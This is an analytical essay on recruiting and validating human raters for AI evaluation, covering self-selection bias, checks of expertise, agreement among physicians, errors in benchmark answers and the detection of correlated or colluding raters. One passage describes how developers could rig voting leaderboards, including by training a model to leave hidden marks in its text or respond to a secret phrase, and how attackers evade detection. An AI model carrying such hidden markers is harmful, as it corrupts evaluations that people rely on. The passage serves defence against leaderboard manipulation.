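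Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, encouraged them to discuss values and controversial subjects, and had them rate the replies. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and different groups tended to raise different subjects. When someone leaves Arena, it loses their questions as well as their votes. If a login drove away most of the people who ask about farming in Swahili, the ranking would contain little evidence about those questions, and reweighting the remaining votes could not supply it.

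A rater's occupation can also matter. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* cites earlier research in which MTurk workers and school teachers rated machine-written text very differently. On 3D Arena, voters favoured textured and brightly rendered objects, but professionals who animate such objects need a clean underlying structure.

Recruiting a broader group of raters is not always enough to capture differences in their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading language models. When the candidate answers all reflect a similar outlook, raters who want something else cannot show it by choosing between them. A platform could therefore spend heavily on keeping its rater pool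 diverse and still learn little from that diversity.

A rater's background probably matters least when a question has a factual answer. On matters of taste, people within the same country or age group also disagree, so keeping one rater from each group would not preserve the range of opinion.

### What people say once someone can trace them

People who stay may also behave differently. On the Korean portal forum, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.2 per cent in the 60 days before the real-name law to 3.7 per cent in the 60 days after it. Over the same period a year earlier, the share had risen. On the newspaper's forum, where people already posted under their real names, it barely changed. This suggests that being traceable made people more careful, even though other users still saw only nicknames.

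But the effect was limited. People who swore in the month before the law were about as likely to swear again in the next month (32 per cent) as a similar group in 2006 (30 per cent), although they may have sworn in fewer of their posts. Global Voices reports that a study by the regulator found that malicious comments across internet forums fell by only 0.9 percentage points in 2008, from 13.9 per cent of messages in 2007. The Constitutional Court of Korea also saw no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly.

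Traceability may improve some kinds of contribution. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* reports that information quality on a Chinese investment platform improved after it introduced real-name verification, relative to a rival platform that adopted the policy at a different time. A rater who clicks carelessly on one of two answers has less reason to fear exposure than someone who spreads false rumours about a company, because the rater's choice looks like a matter of taste.

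On sensitive subjects, traceability could make ratings less candid. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, concluded that people admit to more embarrassing behaviour, such as drug use, when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks. Similarly, a rater who prefers a crude joke or an unpopular political argument might choose the more respectable answer if an employer could see the choice. On sites where raters write their own prompts, they might never ask about an infection, a debt or a wish to leave their religion. The platform would receive honest votes, but on less sensitive questions. The vote count would not show this loss, and a demographic comparison might not either.

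### Why 100,000 volunteers can be worth 1,100 random people

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, gives an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes:

error = correlation × √((N − n)/n) × spread

The error is the difference between the average opinion of participants and that of the whole population. N is the population size and n is the number of participants. The correlation is between taking part and holding a particular opinion, and the spread is the standard deviation of opinion.

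Suppose 1,000,000 people use a chatbot, 100,000 of them rate it, and the correlation is only 0.01. The error is then 0.01 × √(900,000/100,000), or 0.03 times the spread. A random sample of m people typically has an error of 1/√m times the spread, which equals 0.03 when m is about 1,100. The 100,000 ratings are therefore about as accurate as 1,100 ratings from randomly chosen users who all replied.

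A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice. If the million users were evenly split between preferring output A and output B, this correlation would mean that 10.3 per cent of those who prefer A took part, compared with 9.7 per cent of those who prefer B. Output A would receive 51.5 per cent of the votes instead of 50.

Requiring authentication can change both the number of participants and the correlation. The table is based on the same evenly split population and on the assumption that the platform loses 34 per cent of its raters to the check, the same share of good edits that the wikis lost when they required accounts.

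| Situation | Raters | Correlation | Error in percentage points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1,100 |
| Check leaves the correlation unchanged | 66,000 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 700 |
| Check doubles the correlation | 66,000 | 0.02 | 3.8 | 180 |
| Check halves the correlation | 66,000 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 2,800 |

Losing a third of the raters reduces accuracy much less than doubling the correlation does, and a check that happened to make participation more balanced would improve accuracy despite the lost votes. Fraud adds a separate error. If 1 per cent of all votes were dishonest votes for A, they would add about half a point to its share, bringing the total error without a check to 2 points. A check that removed all of that fraud would make the result very slightly more accurate if it left the correlation unchanged, but would nearly double the error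 if it also doubled the correlation.

This problem has badly skewed much larger samples than most AI projects collect. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people a week was much more accurate.

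Open pools have the same weakness, because their raters select themselves. Arena's voters are people who have heard of the site, have time to spare and enjoy comparing models. If 10 million of them voted on behalf of a billion AI users, a correlation of 0.01 between whether people vote and how they would vote would make their votes about as informative as those of 100 randomly chosen users. Requiring a login might make the voters less typical by driving away casual visitors, or more typical by discouraging enthusiasts who don't want the site to track them.

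Checks can also help a platform correct some of the error. A site that knows its voters' countries and ages can give more weight to underrepresented groups, whereas an anonymous site has to guess who is missing. But weighting helps only if the people who took part resemble the missing members of their group, and it cannot restore a group that the check has excluded entirely.

A platform cannot calculate the correlation from its own votes, because it doesn't know what the missing people would have chosen. It could estimate the correlation by offering to pay a random few hundred of the visitors who left at the login page to rate the same outputs without logging in. These answers would also be affected by selection, since some visitors would ignore the offer, but a large difference from the verified raters would be a clear warning.

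## How can a rater's expertise be checked?

Some judgements, such as whether a drug dose is safe or a proof is valid, need knowledge that most people lack, so even a representative sample of users would be the wrong group to ask. To find suitable raters, a platform can consider their credentials, give them an entry test, look at a sample of their work or study their past ratings.

### What each kind of evidence predicts

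| Evidence | What it predicts best | How it can mislead | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Training in a broad field | Forgery, borrowed accounts, outdated knowledge | Self-taught people and holders of unfamiliar foreign degrees |
| Entry test | Answers to similar questions | Help from a chatbot or friend, leaked questions | Experts who won't sit an exam |
| Work sample | Early performance on the same task | Unusual effort during the trial, outside help | People who can't spare time for a trial |
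| Past ratings | Later performance on similar items | A change of account user or type of work | Newcomers |

A platform can check a credential without knowing the field, but most credentials are broad. The same medical licence covers dermatology and cardiology, for example. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the questions and answers in six AI benchmarks, and matched each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. Even with a large team, mostly from Yale, they found suitable experts for only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark, CritPt.

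Credentials also exclude some capable people. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree as their test of literary expertise. They defended this choice by noting that 17 of the 20 young writers on a well-known *New Yorker* list had one. A platform that required the degree would have turned away the other three.

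Requiring a credential achieves little if nobody verifies it, as seems to have been the case in Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme. Handshake AI bans forged documents, misrepresented qualifications and altered or synthetic images, with penalties up to permanent deactivation. However, the company doesn't explain in its policy how it confirms a degree or how many applicants fail, so outsiders can't judge how well the check works.

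An entry test measures knowledge more directly, but only the knowledge its questions cover. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research on 6,342 medical students in which about 80 per cent of the error variance lay at the level of individual questions. A doctor's success on one case is a poor guide to success on the next. The result of a ten-question cardiology test may therefore depend heavily on whether the candidate happens to know those ten cases, and a longer test with varied cases should predict expertise better.

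A work sample, such as a trial batch of ratings, tests candidates on the job itself, which matters because someone who knows a lot of chemistry may still miss an error in a fluent explanation. But a qualified person has to grade the sample, and a candidate may take more care over 20 trial items than over the next 2,000.

### Entry tests that AI models can pass

Ansari and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that passing an unsupervised test no longer proves much about a rater's expertise. After they corrected or removed faulty questions and fixed the grading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 92 per cent on a set of undergraduate physics problems and 90 per cent on a set that extends to Olympiad difficulty, both without tools. With tools, it averaged 87 per cent on problems in condensed matter theory and 87.5 per cent on CritPt, which covers research-level physics. A candidate who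 knew no physics could usually clear an 80 per cent pass mark by pasting such questions into a chatbot.

These were benchmarks, not labelling companies' own entry tests. But an entry test for physics raters is unlikely to be harder than CritPt, and it has the same weakness if its questions have short, definite answers. A closed-book rule helps only if someone supervises the candidate.

Platforms could instead build tests from the mistakes that models still make. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol answered 45 of the 462 questions in the corrected sets correctly in fewer than half of its attempts. On one question, it repeatedly used a particular wavelength despite an instruction not to. On another, it applied a rule about an exploding projectile's centre of mass to fragments that could land at different times. A candidate could read one of these answers and try to find the error,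 which is close to what expert raters do. There are few such questions, though, and a newer model may answer them correctly.

### Records of past ratings

Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a scoring system for three people who transcribed, translated and extracted facts from calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. They didn't rate AI outputs, but they are a comparable group. Each batch of 30 recordings included three that doctors or other trusted staff had already annotated, and the annotators didn't know which. The system compared their work with the trusted annotations and kept a running average of each person's scores. It also froze the trusted annotations when a batch began, so that later corrections to them couldn't change old scores.

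Khan chose hidden answers over agreement between annotators because three people who mishear a word in the same way agree perfectly and are all wrong. But the three hidden items in each batch reveal little about a person's accuracy. If each item were simply right or wrong, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would get all three right in about half of batches. Estimating that person's accuracy to within 8 percentage points would take about 100 hidden items, or 17 working days at Khan's limit of two batches a day.

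In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of evidence about their annotators to build a dataset of preferences between Chinese AI responses. All 29 full-time annotators had bachelor's degrees, and a system assigned them prompts according to their subject knowledge and past performance. Two annotators judged each prompt separately and had to reach 90 per cent agreement, discussing or escalating any differences. Two further teams each checked 30 per cent of the work and were themselves tested with gold questions. Even so, about 20 to 22 per cent of the human judgements in the benchmark conflicted with the final rankings, compared with 26 to 32 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements.

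A good record can also go out of date when the tasks change, even if the rater is as skilled as before. Someone with an excellent record of rating news summaries may be unable to judge a contract.

### How often physicians agree

Licensed physicians often disagree about AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 grades from HealthBench, an OpenAI medical benchmark for which 186 physicians judged whether AI responses met criteria such as seeking missing information. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Two people assigning passes at random at the physicians' overall rate of 77 per cent would disagree about 35 per cent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians did better than chance, but not overwhelmingly. HealthBench's developers reported lower agreement, of 55 to 75 per cent, probably because their measure gave the rarer failing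 grades as much weight as passes.

Leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, and the identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades. The physicians may still have differed in skill, because the 2.4 per cent mainly reflects differences in leniency, and two equally lenient doctors can pass different answers. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that grading within one's own specialty made a difference, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed an effect.

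The wording of the case mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28 per cent of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13 per cent where it was clear. The rate was also only 13 per cent where medicine had no settled answer. A platform might therefore reduce disagreement more by adding the patient's age and medication to a question than by hiring doctors with better credentials. The improvement would probably be modest, because ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

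In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians made 82,500 matched decisions about Chinese medical AI answers. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. The difficult cases were often answers that seemed broadly sensible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug.

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were excellent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at the same borderline breast biopsies reached the same conclusion only 53 per cent of the time. They also note that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A rater who agrees with other doctors could therefore still be copying a chatbot.

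### Expert-written answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A platform needs reliable answers to test raters against, and even experts get some of those answers wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and offered $500,000 in prizes. The reviewers also had graduate degrees, but they didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

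The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote questions rather than rating AI outputs, but AI models are marked against their answers. In the project's own audit of 300 questions, experts disputed 15.4 per cent of the answers, even after the question writers had a chance to respond. The figure was about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health, and 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. The research organisation FutureHouse put the share of wrong or misleading answers in biology and chemistry at about 29 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Much of the difference between 18 and 29 per cent may come from how many experts must object before an answer is counted.

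In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and remained uncertain about 689. Some revisions clarified a question, and the uncertain group includes questions that need a rarer specialist, so these figures don't show that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong.

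Ansari and colleagues examined 98 physics questions from the exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or the official answer, four to the grading and only eight to the model. The 98 questions aren't representative of the exam, because they were chosen where the model and the answer key disagreed. But they came from a set of 202 physics questions, so at least 86 of that set, or 43 per cent, were faulty by the physicists' standard, which counted a missing assumption as a fault.

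The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. They accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed, and a question with a wrong official answer will nearly always pass that filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 80 per cent of the 950 sound ones. That leaves 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent with no change in the contributors' competence.

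Labelling companies could create the same problem by choosing gold questions that most candidates or models get wrong. A real expert would then be marked wrong on some of them despite answering correctly.

### When there is no right answer

Expertise matters less for questions of taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked AI models and writers with MFA training to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Some of the AI passages came from ordinary prompting, and others from a model fine-tuned on the imitated author's books. Two groups compared the passages without knowing who wrote them: 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific.

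| AI method and question | MFA-trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Kappa, MFA-trained | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, better writing | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompting, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning, better writing | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

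(The percentages for prompting follow from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.)

With ordinary prompting, MFA-trained readers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on which writing was better. The MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage that detection software identified as AI-written, while general readers barely penalised such passages. The MFA-trained readers also agreed with each other much more. Their agreement could reflect better judgement, but people who attend similar writing programmes may just learn to like the same things. Low agreement among general readers doesn't prove they were careless, since their tastes may differ.

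*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shrank the gap between expert and lay preferences on writing quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. Its kappa figures for experts match those of Chakrabarty and colleagues exactly, so it probably analyses much of the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which average readers often preferred AI writing and literary experts preferred professional writers. Those studies used different AI models and human writers, which may account for some of the contrast. *The Reader is the Metric* also found that one group of readers, mostly lay people, particularly valued readability and varied vocabulary.

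On a question like this, an MFA shows whose taste the rating represents. A literary magazine might reasonably want the 28 writers' judgment, while a company making bedtime stories for a mass audience would learn more from the 516.

Many AI answers involve both fact and taste. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care doctors and two AI systems, using ten scenarios that two patient actors each completed. Rankings based on the total score for case-specific criteria were very consistent between the two actors' consultations (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Consistency was poor on whether the clinician had explained things clearly or addressed the patient's concerns. A platform could ask doctors whether the dose in an answer was right and ask patients whether they understood the answer.

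### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

For questions that do have right answers, a platform can estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. The usual method dates from 1979 and takes its name from the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It works as follows:

1. Treat the majority's choice on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Score every rater against these provisional answers.
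3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to raters who scored well.
4. Score the raters against the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge whether the same large set of medical answers is safe. Their true accuracies are 90, 80 and 60 per cent, but the platform doesn't know this. The first round scores them against the majority judgement and gives 88, 86 and 70 per cent. Cleo's score is too high because her own votes helped to decide the majority. The second round gives 86, 84 and 63 per cent, and with enough further rounds the estimates approach the true values.

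This is possible because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. If two raters with accuracies p and q make independent errors, then:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ana and Ben agree on 74 per cent of items, Ana and Cleo on 58 per cent, and Ben and Cleo on 56 per cent. The left-hand side is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64. This equals (2p − 1)² for Ana, so her p is 0.9.

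Ben and Cleo outvote Ana on 12 per cent of the items, but she is right on 60 per cent of those. Once the method has estimated her accuracy, it uses her answer on these items, which raises the share of correct final answers from 87.6 to 90 per cent. The full version estimates separate error rates for each type of answer, so it can represent a rater who catches nearly every dangerous response but also flags many safe ones.

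The method has several weaknesses:

- It needs overlap. Two raters who judge the same items have one agreement rate between them, which isn't enough to work out two accuracies. In HealthBench, 94 per cent of cases had exactly two graders, so an analyst would have to rely on physicians having worked with different partners.
- It assumes that most raters do better than chance. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 per cent would produce the same agreement rates as 90, 80 and 60. If most raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, the method will conclude that the doctor who disagrees is unreliable. A few gold questions can correct this.
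- It assumes independent errors. Raters who copy the same chatbot agree with each other and look accurate. Items that differ greatly in difficulty cause a milder version of the problem, because everyone tends to fail on the same hard ones.
- It assumes that a right answer exists. On matters of taste, it treats an unusual preference as a mistake.

### How much more an expert's vote should count

When two answers are equally likely beforehand and raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is:

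weight = log(p/(1 − p))

An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of log(9), or 2.20, and a lay rater who is right 60 per cent of the time gets log(1.5), or 0.41. The expert's vote therefore counts as much as about 5.4 lay votes. If five such lay raters all disagree with the expert, the expert is still more likely to be right, but if six do, the lay raters are more likely to be right, by 56 per cent to 44. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

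Counting every vote equally can waste an expert's knowledge. Suppose one expert is right 90 per cent of the time and four lay raters are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the platform would do better to ask the expert alone. If it weights each vote by the log-odds that the rater is right, the four lay raters together cannot outvote the expert, and accuracy rises to 90 per cent.

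The weights depend on good estimates of accuracy. A rater who gets all ten test questions right has a measured accuracy of 100 per cent, which would give them an infinite weight. A common remedy adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. This rater then has 11 right out of 12, and a weight of 2.40.

It takes far more than six lay raters to replace the expert, because they seldom all agree. A simple majority of 60 per cent raters has the following accuracy:

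| Lay raters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 21 | 83% |
| 41 | 90% |

The number of lay raters needed is very sensitive to their accuracy. Nine are enough if each is right 70 per cent of the time, but about 163 are needed if each is right 55 per cent of the time. If the typical lay rater is right less than half the time, as can happen when a wrong answer sounds more convincing, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. All these figures assume that the raters' errors are independent.

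## How can raters' independence be checked?

The 41 lay raters can together match an expert only if they make their mistakes independently. Raters can lose that independence in four ways, and identity checks mainly address one of them, a single person holding several accounts.

| What goes wrong | Example | What an identity check achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One person uses several accounts | A rater votes five times under five names | Usually prevents it, unless the accounts are rented or borrowed |
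| Raters confer | Five colleagues settle each answer in a group chat | Nothing, because all five are real people |
| Raters consult the same AI model | Forty doctors paste their questions into one chatbot | Nothing |
| Raters have a stake in the result | A developer's staff vote for its model | Supplies a name, which may lead to an employer |

A platform gets fewer independent opinions than ratings when one person uses several accounts, or when raters confer or rely on the same AI model. Raters with a stake in the result can also vote the same way, even if they have never met.

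### How many raters a correlated group is worth

Suppose the errors of any two raters in a group have the same correlation, r. The average of n such ratings is then as precise as the average from a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent ratings, each with variance v, has variance v/n. A correlation of r between the raters raises this to (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance. With 41 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 41/5, or 8.2. It can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, however many raters the platform adds.

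| Correlation | 41 raters are worth | 1,000 raters are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors is easy to overlook. If two raters are each wrong on 40 per cent of items, it raises the share on which both are wrong from 16 to 18.4 per cent. Yet a majority of nine independent raters with that error rate is right only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for 41. This comparison is rough because, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the effective number measures the precision of an average and doesn't directly predict how often a majority is right.

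Correlations of this size can arise without any misconduct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used reasoning questions about short texts, each labelled by 100 people, and estimated that ten people per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. These people were a comparable group but did not rate AI outputs. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each question's pool, so the correlation reflects only that some questions divide people more than others, and ten people who had conferred would be equivalent to fewer independent ones.

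When raters' votes on the same prompt are correlated, a platform needs more votes, but it can reduce the extra number by spreading its raters over more prompts. Lee (2026), *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula by which a platform needs about 731 independent votes to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that people prefer one model to another 56 per cent of the time. If ten raters judge each prompt and their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the platform needs 1.9 times as many votes, or about 1,390. Collecting one vote on each of 731 prompts would avoid the need for extra votes. Spreading the votes would not help if the raters shared a bias that applied to every prompt, such as a chatbot's tendency to favour long answers.

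### When the project itself allows shared influence

Some projects let raters use AI models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, allowed annotators to use search engines, general AI assistants and specialised models for mathematics or code. They prohibited annotators from relying entirely on AI, held them responsible for the final judgement and counted the results as human annotation. An AI model also wrote a guideline for each item on how to decide which answer was better. Annotators worked from these guidelines, but also checked and edited them.

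AI help is sensible when the question is whether a program runs. On a question of tone, however, it gives everyone who judges an item the same AI-written starting point. The human labels then served as examples for AI models that labelled many more pairs, so a shared mistake could spread far beyond the items people had judged. The resulting reward models did very well on seven benchmarks, which suggests that AI help need not spoil the labels. But we can't tell from labels collected this way how often people would have disagreed with the AI models if they had worked alone.

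Raters can also lose their independence by discussing their labels. In *CHEEMS*, Wen and colleagues told pairs of annotators to discuss their differences and settle them by the guidelines rather than their personal judgement. This makes labels more consistent but can make them look more reliable than they are.

Suppose two raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors. They agree on 68 per cent of items, and are right on 94 per cent of those. If they then discuss the rest and the more stubborn rater always prevails, but is right on only half of the disputed items, their agreement rises to 100 per cent but the accuracy of their final labels is only 80 per cent. Someone who mistook those labels for two independent judgements would expect 94 per cent accuracy. If the discussion instead settled every dispute correctly, accuracy would reach 96 per cent. A project can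 check whether discussion improved accuracy by keeping the labels from before it and testing both sets against items with known answers.

### Different chatbots make many of the same mistakes

Asking raters to use different chatbots would do little to restore their independence. Hossain and colleagues had AI models from three companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judge 400 preference pairs with trusted answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and 41 raters who simply copied them would be equivalent to no more than that.

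Three models from different companies were about as strongly correlated with each other as three models from Google. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. However, the majority vote of all 11 models was right slightly less often (91.5 per cent) than that of the three models from different companies (93.3 per cent), so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker models' poorer judgement.

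Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when raters' errors are correlated. On one set of 1,000 questions, Kohli found that all nine AI models agreed on 319 and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these mistakes may have been defensible answers to ambiguous questions. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including Dawid–Skene, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated.

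A platform can at least avoid overstating its evidence by treating all the votes on a pair as a single observation. Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant result in 79 per cent of their 100-pair samples from one category when they counted the ten votes on each pair as separate observations, and in 52 per cent when they treated each pair as one observation. This correction works even if nobody knows which judges resemble each other, but it doesn't remove a bias that the judges share.

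### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

High agreement can mean that raters are accurate or that they are copying. Two raters who work independently and are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on about 90 per cent of two-choice items. Two people who copy the same chatbot, each changing 5 per cent of its answers at random, also agree on about 90 per cent, even if the chatbot is right only 70 per cent of the time.

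Gold questions help to tell these pairs apart, because people who work separately should seldom be wrong on the same items. Suppose two raters each miss 20 of 200 gold questions. If their errors were independent, they would share about two misses on average. Fifteen shared misses would mean a correlation of 0.72 between their errors, which would be a strong reason to investigate. The platform must also allow for how hard the questions are. If 20 of them are so hard that each rater misses half, two honest raters would share about six misses. The test also needs far more than ten gold questions, since a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time would miss only about one in ten.

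Testing every pair of raters can also flag many honest pairs, even if the test is rarely wrong. A pool of 1,000 raters contains 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 50 pairs. A platform should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence.

Checking only the average correlation would produce fewer false accusations, but it can miss a small group of raters who answer alike. If eight raters in a pool of 40 always give the same answer and the rest work independently, the average correlation is only 0.036. Yet those eight reduce the effective number of raters to about 17, because their shared view gets eight votes. Counting them as one rater would raise it to 33. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when AI judges' errors were concentrated in a subgroup, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions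 became less reliable.

### Timing, wording and declared interests

Raters who confer may submit the same answers within seconds of one another or give nearly identical reasons. Independent raters can do the same, because colleagues on the same shift start work together and two people who notice the same dangerous dose will probably describe it in similar words. Identical nonsensical responses, which have turned up on Prolific, are much better evidence that raters did not work independently.

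Comparing texts is less useful when a chatbot can write a different explanation for each colluding rater. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models collusion between strangers in academic peer review, a comparable setting. It identifies writing a favourable review that survives other reviewers' scrutiny as the one difficult step in such a scheme, and argues that language models make it easy. A detector of AI-written text would not reveal the collusion if a paper's author drafted the review for a colluding reviewer without using AI.

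Assigning items at random makes it harder for raters to confer. If a platform gives each of 10,000 items to three raters from a pool of 1,000, two particular raters have only about a 6 per cent chance of judging the same item. But the platform then has too few shared items to compare their errors. Random assignment also doesn't stop a group from agreeing in advance to favour one developer's style, or from using the same chatbot.

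Raters can have conflicts of interest even if they never contact each other. A platform can ask raters whether they work for, invest in or compete with a company whose outputs they will judge. Answering takes honest raters a few seconds. Others may lie, but a false declaration gives the platform clear grounds to remove them. A site with anonymous contests can act on a declaration without revealing the models' names, by dropping an employee's votes on the employer's models and their closest rivals and keeping the rest.

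Staff at an AI company are unusually well placed to cheat because they can find out which anonymous answers came from their own model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* explains that a company can log every answer its model gives and check the anonymous answers against that record. It could also train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text or respond to a secret phrase. An identity check might expose an employee who votes under their own name, but not a friend who votes on their behalf.

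### Votes that look unlike other people's

The same paper proposes a test for directed voting. The site uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice, then multiplies these probabilities across all of a user's votes to get the likelihood of that voting record. It also simulates many ordinary users and flags anyone whose record is less likely than 99 per cent of the simulated ones.

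As a simplified example, suppose someone votes in ten contests, in each of which 70 per cent of ordinary users choose the stronger model. An ordinary user has about a 1.1 per cent chance of choosing the weaker model at least seven times, and a 0.16 per cent chance of choosing it at least eight times. At a 1 per cent threshold, the test would therefore flag anyone who chose the weaker model eight or more times.

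The test assumes that honest users have similar preferences. An honest voter who prefers the weaker model 70 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of being flagged after ten votes and a 98 per cent chance after 30. Even among users with typical preferences, a 1 per cent threshold could flag up to 4,770 of the 477,000 people in the paper's voting data. 3D Arena's much stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000 would flag about five, but it would also miss more cheats.

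In simulations, the test caught attackers who favoured their target and voted at random in other contests, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those other contests easily evaded it. The researchers propose publishing slightly altered scores, so that an attacker who copies them votes differently from real users. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

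### Paying for agreement that chance cannot explain

Peer prediction rewards raters for agreeing with each other, without needing a correct answer. A common version pays two raters according to how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their answers match on different items. If both answer A 70 per cent of the time without reading the items, they agree on 58 per cent of them (0.7² + 0.3²). Their answers to different items also match 58 per cent of the time, so they earn nothing.

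The table compares them with two other pairs. It assumes that A is the right answer to half the items, and that the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives the same item the same answer.

| Pair of raters | Match on same item | Match on different items | Score | Score after correcting for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A 70% of the time without reading | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
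| Read everything and are each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without a correction, raters who copy the chatbot earn almost three times as much as raters who read the items. The last column applies the correction by Zhang, Pang and colleagues, which compares only items on which the platform's own chatbot gave the same answer. With this correction, copiers earn nothing and careful raters keep part of their reward.

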